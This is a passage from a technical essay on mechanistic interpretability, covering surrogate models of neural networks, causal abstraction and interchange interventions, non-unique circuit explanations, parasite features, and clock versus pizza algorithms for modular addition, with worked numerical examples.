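Researchers disagree about the cause. Selz and Craig blame errors in the training data, which are estimates of past weather. These errors are about a thousand times larger than the changes they tested. Hassanzadeh and colleagues reply that networks trained on simulator output, which has no such errors, also lack the effect. They blame the lack of small, fast motions in the training data. They add that a network isn't wrong just because it disagrees with a physical model, since much of what scientists believe about error growth comes from such models.

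That last dispute doesn't arise for a surrogate of a neural network, because researchers can make the same change to the network and observe the correct response.

### Open models as stand-ins for closed ones

Many commercial language models are closed, so outsiders can send them text but can't see their weights or activations. Researchers who want to explain a closed model often study an open one and hope that their findings carry over. *Surrogate Fidelity* tested whether they do, using 11 models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. The open models were not trained to imitate the closed ones, so the results show how well existing models work as surrogates, not how well a purpose-built surrogate would work.

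The main test used 3,270 true-or-false questions, each with a passage of text. For each question, the researchers computed a model's log-odds,

ℓ = log P(true) − log P(false)

which requires only the probabilities that some companies reveal. They then removed one sentence at a time and recorded how much ℓ changed. If a model's probability for "true" falls from 0.9 to 0.6 when a sentence disappears, ℓ falls from 2.20 to 0.41, and the sentence gets a score of 1.79.

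They measured agreement between two models as the r² of a linear formula predicting one model's scores from the other's. The median over all pairs was 0.718 for the log-odds and 0.451 for the effects of removing sentences. For pairs of an open and a closed model, the figures were 0.669 and 0.404. When they removed single words instead of sentences, agreement on the effects fell to 0.168 over all pairs. The obvious interpretation is that models often agree on an answer while relying on different parts of the text.

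But much of the agreement on answers was only agreement about which statements are true. Suppose two models each give true statements a log-odds of about 3 and false ones about −3, plus independent random variation with a standard deviation of 1. With equal numbers of true and false statements, r² is 0.81. Among the true statements alone it is 0, because the models share only their average there. The effect of removing a sentence is a difference between two log-odds from the same model, so these averages cancel.

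When the researchers separated the questions by correct answer, most of the gap disappeared:

| Questions | Agreement on log-odds | Agreement on sentence effects |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| Answer is true | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Answer is false | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| Answer is true, both models right | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| Answer is false, both models right | 0.197 | 0.508 |

The last two rows reverse the original result, although keeping only correct answers narrows the range of log-odds, which tends to lower their correlation. The study supports a more limited conclusion than its headline figures suggest. Agreement on answers is a poor guide to agreement on reasons, but it isn't always higher.

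The open models' attention patterns agreed closely, with a median r² of 0.904. But one model's attention accounted for only about 0.2% of the variation in how much removing a sentence affected another model.

A short formula helps to explain how models can look alike inside and still respond differently. The effect of a removal is

Δℓ = ‖Δz‖ × ‖v‖ × cos(Δz, v)

where Δz is the change in the model's final internal state and v is the direction in that state that separates "true" from "false". A large internal change at right angles to v has no effect on the answer. The open models agreed well on the size of the change, with an r² of 0.843, but poorly on its angle to v, with an r² of 0.201.

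A stand-in can still be useful on some questions. On the third of questions where one sentence strongly supported the answer, a Qwen model identified the sentence that mattered most to GPT-4o's answer 82% of the time, compared with 29% for chance and 63% for choosing by word overlap. On the other two-thirds, it did so only 47% of the time. Qwen's confidence in its answers did not predict when it would succeed.

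### Exact equivalents have the same gradients

Every test so far changes an input and observes an output. That sets a logical limit on what these tests can reveal. The slope of a function f at x is

f′(x) = lim (f(x + h) − f(x)) / h, as h goes to 0

and everything on the right-hand side is an output. If two models give the same output for every input in some region, their slopes are the same throughout it, however differently they compute the outputs. The same goes for their responses to larger changes that stay within the region.

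Two programs can compute (x + 1)² in different ways. One adds 1 to x and squares the result, while the other computes x² and 2x separately, then adds them and 1. For x = 3, the first squares 4 to get 16, and the second adds 9, 6 and 1. Both have a slope of 2x + 2, which is 8 at x = 3, and their outputs respond identically to any change in x.

For the same reason, comparing gradients on inputs between −1 and 1 would find no fault with the one-step version of the XOR network.

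The convection networks were not exact equivalents of the simulator. They matched it closely on the flows that occurred but differed from it on nearby flows, which is why gradients could expose the mismatch. Gradients can find such differences efficiently because one backward pass gives the response to a small change in any of 24,576 numbers. They are therefore good evidence about which inputs an output depends on, but weaker evidence about the steps in between.

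Chen and colleagues computed gradients with respect to the fluid's state at each step on the way to step 20, as well as with respect to the inputs. This was possible because the simulator and the networks advance the same fluid by the same interval, so their states correspond at each step. These gradients test how each network gets from one step to the next, but not what its layers do within a single step.

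When two systems give the same output for every input, researchers have to change something inside them to tell them apart. In the two programs for (x + 1)², with x = 3, adding 1 to the first intermediate value changes it from 4 to 5 in one program and from 9 to 10 in the other, so the first returns 25 and the second returns 17.

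## Whether the tests pick out a single mechanism

Before changing a network's internal states to test a proposed algorithm, a researcher must decide which states correspond to which of the algorithm's values. If several algorithms can pass the test, each with its own correspondence, passing is weak evidence for any one of them.

### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction makes this kind of test precise. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if, under some map between them, changing any of the algorithm's variables leads to the same answer as making the matching change to the network states assigned to that variable.

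The following network is a simpler version of one that Geiger, Harding and Icard describe in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025). Its inputs a, b, c and d are each 0 or 1. It decides whether the pairs (a, b) and (c, d) are alike, meaning that both pairs match or both differ. The first layer has four units:

h₁ = ReLU(a − b)
h₂ = ReLU(b − a)
h₃ = ReLU(c − d)
h₄ = ReLU(d − c)

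The later layers compute |h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄| and answer yes if the result is 0.

The proposed algorithm has two variables. S is true if the first pair matches, T is true if the second pair matches, and the algorithm answers yes if S and T are equal. The map assigns h₁ and h₂ together to S, and h₃ and h₄ together to T.

An interchange intervention copies a value from a run on one input, the source, into a run on another, the base. Let the base be 0, 0, 1, 1, where both pairs match and the answer is yes. Let the source be 1, 0, 1, 1, where the first pair differs. Copying S from the source makes S false while T stays true, so the algorithm answers no. In the network, copying h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 0 gives |1 − 0| = 1, so the network also answers no.

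Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the network gives the algorithm's answer. With this map it is 100%. If the map assigned only h₁ to S, some swaps would fail. With the source 0, 1, 1, 1, for example, h₁ is 0 in both runs, so copying it changes nothing and the network still answers yes, while the algorithm answers no. The network would agree with the algorithm on 168 of the 256 combinations of base and source, or about 66%.

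Trained networks rarely keep each variable in its own neurons. Researchers therefore often use distributed alignment search, which expresses a layer's state in new coordinates, swaps some of those coordinates, and converts the result back into activations. Training adjusts the map between activations and coordinates to make the swaps succeed. Geiger and colleagues report that in a network trained on a harder version of the matching task, no sets of neurons corresponded to S and T, but rotating the layer's coordinates revealed both variables.

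### Every explanation of a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether such criteria leave only one explanation. They trained networks on logic functions, keeping the networks small enough to check candidate explanations exhaustively. Their main example is a network that computes XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each.

They searched in two ways. In one, they looked for circuits that still computed XOR after they had removed the rest of the network, and then looked for logic gates that fitted each neuron's activations. In the other, they started with an algorithm made of logic gates and looked for neurons that gave it an interchange-intervention accuracy of 100%. Neither search produced a unique answer:

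| What might have been unique | What they found |
|---|---|
| The circuit that computes XOR | 85 perfect circuits |
| The interpretation of a given circuit | 535.8 on average |
| The algorithm that aligns with the network | Both of the two they tested |
| The place where a given algorithm aligns | Several for each algorithm, 159 in all |

A single neuron can have two interpretations, depending on which activations we count as "true". A unit that computes ReLU(a + b) outputs 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when one of them is 1, and 2 when both are. The unit is an OR gate if "true" means any activation above 0.5, and an AND gate if it means any activation above 1.5. Interpretations of later neurons can build on either choice, so the number of possible interpretations multiplies.

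Some of these counts are less troubling than they look, because the intact network may not rely on a circuit that can compute XOR on its own. Some of the explanations may also differ in detail but share a procedure. The two aligned algorithms are harder to dismiss, because both passed intervention tests on the network itself.

When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that started with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that started with algorithms. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates, which fits the idea that harder tasks leave fewer possible mechanisms. But a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s still had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers.

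Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, looked for the same problem in pretrained language models, using questions that take two steps to answer, such as going from the Eiffel Tower to France and then to Paris. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and set them to the activations they have when the model answers only the first step. This often made the model prefer "France" to "Paris", while doing the same to 12 random neurons never did.

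Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. In 17 of the 28 cases where the whole group changed the preferred answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it alone. This doesn't establish that the model had two mechanisms, because the neurons' effects were roughly additive. Each neuron may have pushed the answer a little in the same direction, in which case any few strong ones would be enough to change it.

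### What an unrestricted map can do

Méloux and colleagues counted explanations in particular networks. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a general result about what happens when the map can be as complex as anyone likes. They make five assumptions:

1. One could list the possible inputs one by one, as with texts or digital images.
2. No two inputs put any layer into the same state.
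3. At every layer, each possible output has some state that leads to it.
4. The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network does the task correctly.

Under these assumptions, every algorithm for the task is a causal abstraction of the network. For each algorithm, some map gives an interchange-intervention accuracy of 100%.

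The proof relies on a layer's state identifying the input. The map can therefore give the state new coordinates, each of which identifies the input by itself. Suppose there are two coordinates, and the map sends the state for input number 5 to (5, 5) and the state for input number 8 to (8, 8). If the first coordinate stands for the algorithm's variable, copying it from a run on input 8 into a run on input 5 gives (8, 5).

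No input produces (8, 5), so the map can assign it to any network state that isn't already in use. Whoever builds the map works out what the algorithm would answer with its variable from input 8 and everything else from input 5, then assigns (8, 5) to a state from which the network gives that answer. Assumption 3 guarantees that such states exist, and there are enough of them for every combination. The map therefore contains a table of the algorithm's answers, and the network only has to turn the chosen state into an output.

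The experiments went further than the theorem, because they included networks that could not do the task. Sutter and colleagues used Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters and sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The algorithm's variable recorded whether the first or the second person named was the giver. With a flexible non-linear map, the accuracy was 100% for untrained models of every size.

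A model with random weights has no procedure for finding the right name, so the map itself must have learned the task. A map tested on names that were not in its training data had low accuracy. The theorem guarantees only that a map exists, not that it can be learned from limited data or will work on new inputs. For one unusual algorithm on a matching task like the one above, even the non-linear maps stayed at about 50% accuracy, apparently because they were too small.

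### The rock that adds numbers

Philosophers had the same worry about physical objects. Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 argued that on a loose enough definition of implementation, almost anything implements almost any computation. A rock warming in the sun passes through a series of temperatures. If we call four of them 1, 3, 6 and 10, the rock has "computed" the running totals of the summing loop for n = 4.

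David Chalmers replied that implementation also requires the right counterfactual structure. The system must have parts that correspond to the parts of the computation, and it must behave correctly in situations that did not arise. If we change the loop's total partway through, the loop keeps adding from the new value. The labels on the rock cover only what happened, so they give us no reason to think the rock would do anything similar.

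Interchange interventions test this kind of counterfactual, but an unrestricted map can pass them all. Geiger and colleagues therefore read the 2025 theorem as a stronger version of the argument Chalmers was answering. They also give an example simple enough to check by hand.

The example circuit for the matching task has two internal variables, D₁ and D₂. D₁ is true if the first pair matches, but it affects nothing. The circuit computes D₂, the final answer, directly from all four inputs and copies it to the output.

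Now let S be D₁, and let T be true whenever D₁ and D₂ are equal. If both pairs match, then D₁ and D₂ are both true. To make S false while keeping T true, a researcher has to set both D₁ and D₂ to false. The output becomes no, as the algorithm predicts. Every other swap also gives the predicted output, so the accuracy is 100%, although the circuit never combines a judgement about the first pair with one about the second. The swaps succeed because the map changes D₂ along with D₁.

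Geiger and colleagues are inclined to accept that this circuit implements the algorithm in a minimal sense. Anyone who knows the map can use the algorithm to control the circuit and predict the results. But they don't think every such implementation provides a good explanation, because a good explanation should also help people predict what the system will do with new inputs.

### Limits on the map

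The most common remedy is to allow only linear maps or, more strictly, rotations. This assumes that networks encode information linearly. In the Pythia experiments, the accuracy of linear maps followed the model's performance on the task during training, though it was sometimes higher. But Csordás and colleagues found non-linear encodings in small recurrent networks. Geiger and colleagues knew of no such encodings in a pretrained large language model.

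A researcher who allows only linear maps will miss any variable that the network encodes non-linearly, but one who allows more complex maps may find variables that the network doesn't have. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma, and they know of no principled way to choose how complex a map should be.

Another option is to stop the map from mixing parts of the network that belong to different variables. In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) studied representations in which each concept has its own block of coordinates. They proved that any reversible change of coordinates within a block preserves every causal abstraction built on those blocks. Moving coordinates to new positions also preserves these abstractions if the researcher keeps track of the moves. Every other reversible change breaks at least one of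 them.

In one of their examples, a change that mixes two variables turns the instruction "set this variable to 0" into "copy the other variable's current value". A researcher could therefore require that changing one of the algorithm's variables mean setting one block to fixed values. This requirement rules out the map for the circuit with the idle D₁, because making S false requires a value of D₂ that depends on T. But the researcher must already know the right blocks.

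Linear maps can also create variables that a network doesn't use. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, imagine a language model with an extra neuron that records whether a sentence's subject is male or female but has no outgoing connections. Its activation, g, is −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman". The model writes "is" when another number, s, is negative and "are" when s is positive. Since "man" and "woman" are both singular, s is −1 for both.

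The linear map u = g, v = g − s gives u = −1 and v = 0 for "man", and u = 1 and v = 2 for "woman". Copying u from "woman" into the sentence about the man gives u = 1 and v = 0, which converts back to g = 1 and s = 1. The model now writes "are", as if the subject's gender controlled the verb. This happens because raising g while holding v fixed also raises s, although g has no effect on s in the model.

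Sutter and colleagues call such a combination a parasite feature. They proved that a linear map can link two unrelated directions in this way if one direction separates the inputs into sufficiently tight groups and the other steers the output. A rotation can also do this under stricter conditions.

They also found a case that researchers might plausibly have taken for a real mechanism. Llama 3.1 8B answers two-digit additions correctly 99.1% of the time. One hypothesis is that it records whether the last digits add up to ten or more and so require carrying a one. If so, copying "no carry" from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Earlier work had failed to find this variable with rotations, but adding a small linear map on two coordinates made the swaps work.

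When Sutter and colleagues removed those two coordinates from Llama's state, the model still got 98.8% of the additions right, compared with about 99.1% when random pairs were removed. This is strong evidence that Llama doesn't need the supposed carry variable to add. It doesn't prove that the coordinates were unused, because language models can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

### More tests

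The carry experiment also supports using more than one test, because the swaps succeeded but the removal exposed the problem. Combining tests assumes that a wrong explanation is unlikely to pass all of them. The XOR network had 45,543 circuit interpretations. If three tests each independently rejected 90% of the wrong ones, about 46 would remain, and more would remain if the tests shared a weakness.

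Yavuz gives an example of shared weaknesses. In a small Qwen model, switching off 12 chosen neurons reduced the model's preference for the right answer to questions about capital cities by 27%. Switching off random neurons had almost no effect, and the result held for rephrased and new questions. But the chosen neurons' activations were nearly the same for every question, and replacing them with activations from other capital questions changed almost nothing. There was therefore no evidence that these neurons carried information about any particular city.

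New inputs provide another test, and Geiger and colleagues give it the most weight. If a child uses the algorithm with S and T to judge whether pairs of shapes and faces match, the child should also succeed with arrows, provided they can tell up from down. A map that has memorized its training examples will usually fail such a test, as the Pythia maps did with new names. The test assumes that the system treats new inputs the same way as old ones. A network that has memorized some answers may not, so an explanation could fail on new inputs and still be right about the old ones.

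*Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* proposes tests of the individual steps, on the grounds that interchange-intervention accuracy doesn't directly check whether internal states agree. The researcher supplies two translations, one from network states to the algorithm's symbols and one from symbols back to states. Four conditions must then hold with high probability on a stated distribution of inputs:

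| | Internal states | Final output |
|---|---|---|
| One step | Given the same translated state, the algorithm's step gives the same result as the network's | Replacing one network step with the algorithm's step leaves the output unchanged |
| All steps so far | After the same number of steps from the input, the algorithm and the translated network agree | Replacing all the steps so far leaves the output unchanged |

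Testing single steps isn't enough, because errors build up. If each of ten steps is right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, the whole sequence is right only about 60% of the time.

These conditions assume that the translations do none of the computation themselves. If the translations can be arbitrarily complex, the translation into symbols can recover the input from the network's state and run the algorithm itself up to that step. The translation back can pick any state from which the network gives the algorithm's answer. All four conditions then hold whatever the network's own steps are, as long as the algorithm and the network give the same outputs. Compositional tests therefore still require limits on the translations.

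### Living with several explanations

Méloux and colleagues also consider whether uniqueness matters. Physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, that start from different quantities but make the same predictions. Someone who only wants to correct a model's answers may not mind that two different sets of neurons would work.

This reply assumes that the explanations agree about the results of everything their user will do. The two algorithms that fit the XOR network agree with it on the swaps the researchers tested, but they might lead to different predictions if a neuron took a value that no input produces. If the purpose is to find out which procedure the network follows, several incompatible explanations don't answer the question.

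### When the surrogate comes with its own map

A transcoder's decoder fixes much of the map before anyone proposes an algorithm. To raise a feature's activation, a researcher adds a multiple of its decoder weights to the network's state. This change is linear, and the weights were trained to reproduce the network's MLP outputs, not to make a particular swap succeed. The proof of the 2025 theorem requires picking a separate network state for every new combination of values, which the researcher therefore can't do.

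A fixed decoder makes a successful intervention more informative. Researchers made Claude 3.5 Haiku answer "Sacramento" by activating California features that had not been trained to produce that answer when activated. A perfect score from a map trained on the swaps themselves is weaker evidence. A fixed decoder would also have exposed the circuit with the idle D₁, because switching off a surrogate feature for S that changed only D₁ would have had no effect on the output.

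Researchers still decide which features to group, how strongly to change them and at which layer. Each choice they make after seeing the results restores some of the freedom that the decoder removed. They can limit this by making the choices on one set of prompts and testing them on another.

A fixed map can also contain misleading features. Sutter and colleagues speculate that a sparse autoencoder could merge a direction that separates inputs with an unrelated direction that steers outputs. Activating the merged feature would change the answer as predicted, even if the network never connects the two directions. Transcoders may be at least as prone to this problem, because each feature has separate weights for reading and writing.

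Retraining a transcoder produces a different decoder and so a different map. But if two transcoders divide a concept into different features and the groups as a whole carry the same information, claims about the groups can carry over from one to the other. Zaghw and colleagues trained small autoencoders separately on artificial data and moved interventions on whole blocks between them with roughly the same effects. This result is a reason to test groups of features instead of single ones, though the groups in two transcoders of a language model may not correspond this well, so their correspondence needs to be checked.

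A decision tree fitted to a network's outputs has no decoder, so a researcher has to search the network for states that correspond to the tree's checks. The more complex the maps they allow in that search, the less they can learn about the network from a successful swap.

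## At what level two mechanisms count as the same

After matching a surrogate's states to a network's, a researcher still has to decide how closely their steps must agree. GCC's version of the summing loop, which adds two numbers per pass, can count as the same procedure as the plain loop or a different one. Marr's levels don't determine which, because people can describe a single algorithm in more or less detail. Researchers have openly disagreed about this question for small networks that learn modular addition.

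### The clock and the pizza

Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock. Five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock, so 9 + 5 is 2. Networks trained on this task often learn to place the numbers around a circle, and there are at least two ways to add numbers arranged this way.

The clock procedure adds angles. Measured clockwise from 12, the number 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. These angles add up to 420°, which is a full turn plus 60°, the angle of the number 2.

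The pizza procedure takes the midpoint of the straight line between the two numbers. For 9 and 5, the midpoint lies in the direction of 210°. Averaging two angles halves their sum, so the procedure doubles 210° to get 420°, and the answer is again 2.

If the dial has a radius of 1, the midpoint's distance from the centre is the cosine of half the angle between the numbers, ignoring any minus sign. The numbers 9 and 5 are 120° apart, so the distance is cos 60° = 0.5. It varies with the gap between the numbers, even when the answer stays the same:

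| Sum | Direction of midpoint | Distance from centre | Doubled angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 30° | 1 | 60° |
| 8 + 6 | 210° | 0.87 | 420°, or 60° |
| 9 + 5 | 210° | 0.5 | 420°, or 60° |
| 10 + 4 | none | 0 | none |

The numbers 10 and 4 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre, which has no direction. The midpoint of 9 and 3 is also the centre, so the pizza procedure gives the same result for both pairs, even though the first sum is 2 and the second is 0. A network can avoid this problem by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, because two numbers that are opposite on one circle usually aren't opposite on another.

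The procedures also need different operations. The clock has to multiply, because cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B. The pizza needs only sums and absolute values, which are easy to build from ReLU units. It can approximate cos 2t as |cos t| − |sin t|.

In both cases the network gives every possible answer c a score and chooses the highest. For inputs a and b, the scores are

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

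pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

where w is the angle between neighbouring numbers, here 30°. For 9 + 5, the right answer scores 1 with the clock and 0.5 with the pizza.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, looked for these differences in one-layer transformers that had learned to add modulo 59. One network had ordinary attention, and the other had constant attention, which always weights both inputs equally. Both always gave the right answer. In the network with constant attention, the right answer's score depended strongly on the gap between the inputs. This network got 0.17 and the other got 0.85 on a measure that is 0 when the gap explains all the variation in that score and close to 1 when it explains almost none.

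The networks also differed in their sensitivity to the two positions. The pizza algorithm starts by adding the positions, so a small change in either has the same effect. The sensitivities to the two positions had a cosine similarity of 0.99 in the network with constant attention and 0.33 in the other. Zhong and colleagues concluded that the first network used the pizza algorithm and the second used the clock. When they reduced the first network to a single circle, the pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in its scores and the clock formula for about 75%.

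A clock surrogate of the pizza network could therefore get every answer right and still predict the scores noticeably worse than a pizza surrogate. But these two procedures don't cover everything networks learn. The study found that only about a third of its one-layer transformers met its standard for circles, and it left the rest mostly unexplained.

### One abstract algorithm

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) argues that clocks and pizzas are two versions of one algorithm based on the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us find a number from its remainders. For example, on a twelve-hour dial, the answer to 9 + 5 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, so it must be 2, 5, 8 or 11. It also leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4, so it must be 2, 6 or 10. The answer is therefore 2, the only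 number in both groups.

A dial of 13 numbers has no such groups, because 13 is prime. But a neuron can respond most strongly to 0, 3, 5, 8 and 10, which are as evenly spaced as five numbers can be on that dial. McCracken and colleagues call such a group an approximate coset. The neuron's response rises and falls five times around the dial, so its frequency is 5. Neurons with other frequencies pick out other groups, and the network outputs the number that fits the groups best overall.

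Suppose a network on this dial uses frequencies 5 and 1, and each adds a cosine to every number's score. The right answer scores 1 + 1 = 2. The number eight places past it gets 0.89 from frequency 5, which hardly distinguishes it from the right answer, but −0.75 from frequency 1, for a total of 0.14.

A network doesn't need many frequencies. McCracken and colleagues proved that if it picks m of them at random for a dial of n numbers, the right answer beats every other by more than δm with probability at least ρ, provided that

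m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

With δ = 0.25 and ρ = 0.5, six frequencies are enough for 59 numbers and twelve for 5,900.

They tested the idea on transformers with one to four layers, including both of Zhong and colleagues' designs, and on networks of the same depths without attention. They used many training settings and dials of both prime and composite size. In the first layer of every type of network, the input to most neurons closely matched a sum of two waves, one for each number being added. Under many settings, the network still answered perfectly when they replaced the neurons' inputs with fitted waves, though later layers of transformers also needed waves in the sum a + b. The number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of the dial's size. On a dial of 66 numbers, all types of network tended to use frequencies that pick out exact groups.

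Networks with a single hidden layer and no learned embedding of the numbers used about n/2 frequencies, while the other networks used only a few.

McCracken and colleagues explain when two mechanisms count as the same by comparing them to versions of breadth-first search, which explores a graph by visiting all of a point's neighbours before going further. Programmers can write it with different data structures, and the machine code may look quite different, but it is still breadth-first search. Similarly, they count any neural network as using their algorithm if it takes a small number of frequencies and uses each to pick out approximate cosets that contain the answer.

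Under this standard, the definition of an approximate coset hardly limits its size, so even the set of all the numbers on the dial would qualify. The wave-shaped responses and the number of frequencies test the theory more strictly than the presence of approximate cosets does.

### A disc where the clock should have a ring

McCracken and colleagues accepted that clock and pizza circuits compute their features in very different ways. Later that year, several of the same researchers went further and argued in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) that networks don't normally learn the clock.

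Their argument starts from the two waves that a first-layer neuron receives:

cos(A + φ₁) + cos(B + φ₂)

where A and B are the angles of the two inputs, and φ₁ and φ₂ are shifts that the network learns. If the shifts are equal, the sum becomes

cos φ × (cos A + cos B) − sin φ × (sin A + sin B)

The two bracketed terms are twice the midpoint's coordinates, so the neuron depends only on the midpoint, as in the pizza algorithm. If the shifts are unrelated, a group of such neurons represents the two positions separately, which takes four numbers. Neither case produces the angle sum that the clock algorithm uses.

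Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues then examined a clock network that Zhong and colleagues published. Under the clock procedure, the states entering the neurons should form a ring, because every angle sum lies on the circle. Instead, they formed a filled disc nearly identical to the pizza network's, and two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation. A network that received the two inputs side by side, without attention, did use four dimensions.

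The disc is strong evidence that the two published networks have similar states at this stage. But Zhong and colleagues found clear differences in scores and sensitivities between the two kinds of network, so they aren't alike throughout.

If Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues are right, a surrogate that adds angles would correctly describe the coarse procedure, in which the network places numbers on circles, combines them and reads off an answer, but it would be wrong about how the network combines them. That error may not matter to someone who only wants to know whether the network has memorized its answers, though it would matter to someone who wants to know which sums the network answers with the least confidence, because a clock surrogate gives no reason to expect lower confidence when the two numbers are nearly opposite on a circle.

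### Different circuits that do the same job

In language models, researchers often compare mechanisms by comparing circuits. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested whether different circuits mean different mechanisms. They gave five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, a copying task. Each prompt contains a sequence such as A B C D, then other words, then A B C, and the model has to continue with D. The words came from one of four frequency bands or from a mixture of all four.

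An algorithm found each circuit by removing connections between a model's components when doing so hardly changed the output. Three runs for each model and frequency band of words gave 75 circuits. The overlap between two circuits is the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in either. In the largest model, circuits from different bands had an average overlap of 0.366, while circuits from repeated runs on the same band overlapped by 0.385. Because repeated runs differed almost as much as bands did, the low overlap between bands is not good evidence that the model copies rare and common words differently.

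The circuits mostly worked when exchanged. In the largest model, they had an average accuracy of 0.88 on their own band and 0.86 on the others. But circuits for the two rarer bands scored 92.1% on the more common words, while circuits for the more common words scored only 71.7% on the rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to size, because the circuits for rarer words were larger and contained most of the connections in the others.

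They also started from the connections that all five sets of words shared and added those found for only one set. If the added connections were specialized, they should mainly have helped on that set. In the largest model, they raised accuracy by 0.756 on that set and by 0.733 on the others.

To check that the test could tell different mechanisms apart, the researchers also trained small transformers to follow two rules. A cue at the start of the prompt told the model either to copy from the prompt or to answer from a memorized table. In six models, separate tests confirmed that the two rules relied on different components. Circuits for the same rule worked almost perfectly when exchanged, scoring 0.999, but circuits for different rules scored 0.58 on each other's prompts.

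How complete a circuit looked depended on the level of evaluation. The strict method keeps only the connections in the circuit, while the loose one keeps every outgoing connection of any component that has at least one connection in the circuit. For the largest model, the shared connections alone had an accuracy of about 0.12 by the strict method and 0.97 by the loose one. Someone who used only the loose method would think these connections were nearly the whole mechanism and miss that the model needs others, which vary from run to run.

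Exchanging circuits still mainly tests what they do. If a model had two independent ways to copy, two circuits could each contain a different one and both pass. Bayat Makou and colleagues say their results are consistent with such redundancy but don't establish it. Their best evidence for a single mechanism is that the shared connections included most of the attention heads known to do this kind of copying. Also, when they swapped internal states between prompts from different bands in the four larger models, the output followed the swapped state as reliably as it did for swaps within a band. They did not test whether the model treats the bands differently at particular word positions or in features inside a component.

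### Comparing networks without interpreting them

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* proposes a way to test whether two networks share an interpretation before anyone has written it down. It counts two interpretations as the same if every network that implements one also implements the other.

To apply it, the researcher makes variants of each network by changing parts that don't matter for the task. They then compare a network's internal states with those of its own variant and those of the other network, using how well a linear formula converts one set of states into another. If the two networks share an interpretation, the variant should be closer only about half the time. The score is

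1 − |s/n − 1|

where n is the number of rounds, each with two comparisons, and s is the number of comparisons in which the variant was at least as close. In 100 rounds, a variant that is closer in 100 of the 200 comparisons gives a score of 1. If it is closer in 150, the score is 0.5, and if it is always closer, the score is 0.

The researchers first tried this on networks whose procedures they knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six procedures and built 100 networks for each. Four procedures sort the list first and then check it in different ways, for example by testing whether odd and even numbers alternate. The other two look for duplicates without sorting. Pairs of networks with the same procedure scored high, pairs with different sorting procedures averaged 0.43, and pairs with one sorting and one non-sorting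 procedure averaged 0.01. The score of 0.43 is reasonable because the sorting procedures share their first step and differ afterwards.

They also tested language models on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", which should end with "Mary". Earlier studies had found one circuit for this in GPT-2 models and a different one in Pythia models. The average score was 0.73 within one family, 0.92 within the other, and 0.13 between the two. By this test, a Pythia model with 160 million parameters could serve as a surrogate for one with 2.8 billion on this task. A few pairs from different families scored higher than expected, and the researchers could not explain why.

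The method compares states more directly than it compares the steps between them. It would probably count two networks as the same if both held only the totals 1, 3, 6 and 10, even if just one computed each total from the previous one.

This method also doesn't remove the choice of level. The researchers acknowledge that the changes used to make the variants determine the level of the comparison. If someone treats the last step of a sorting procedure as unimportant and varies it freely, all the sorting networks will agree.

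### Who chooses the level

The same study proves that researchers have to fix a level of description. If they may describe networks as coarsely as they like, any two networks with the same outputs share an interpretation. The proof describes each network as a single step from input to output, and at that level the summing loop and the formula are indistinguishable.

A shared implementation doesn't show that two mechanisms are the same either. Suppose a program runs both the loop and the formula and averages their results, so for n = 4 it averages 10 and 10. The loop and the formula each accurately describe part of this program, so they share an implementation even though they compute the sum in different ways.

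A description can also be too detailed. If mechanisms had to match in the order of neurons within a layer, or in every connection that varies between searches for the same circuit, hardly any surrogate could share a mechanism with its target.

Bayat Makou and colleagues cite the biologist Denis Noble's view that no level of causation in a complex system is privileged. If he is right, whoever makes the claim must choose the level, and their purpose gives them a reason to prefer one. Shapiro's test for distinct realizations supports this, since it counts only differences that are causally relevant to the function. If the function is to give the right answer on a small dial, the midpoint's distance from the centre matters, because the procedure fails when that distance is zero, but the order of the neurons never does.

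A researcher could still pick whatever level makes their surrogate look right, but two checks limit this. First, the level should distinguish systems that are known to work differently, which researchers can test on the two-rule transformers and the six list-checking procedures. Describing a network as a single step fails this check. Second, repeating the analysis at that level on the same network should lead to the same conclusion, which rules out comparing individual connections from single runs.

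Many levels will pass both tests, so the researcher should name one before comparing the models. If the surrogate fails at that level, a coarser claim may still be true, but it supports fewer predictions. For example, "the network combines several frequencies" could be true of all the modular addition networks with circles, but it can't be used to predict what would happen if the midpoint were moved closer to the centre.
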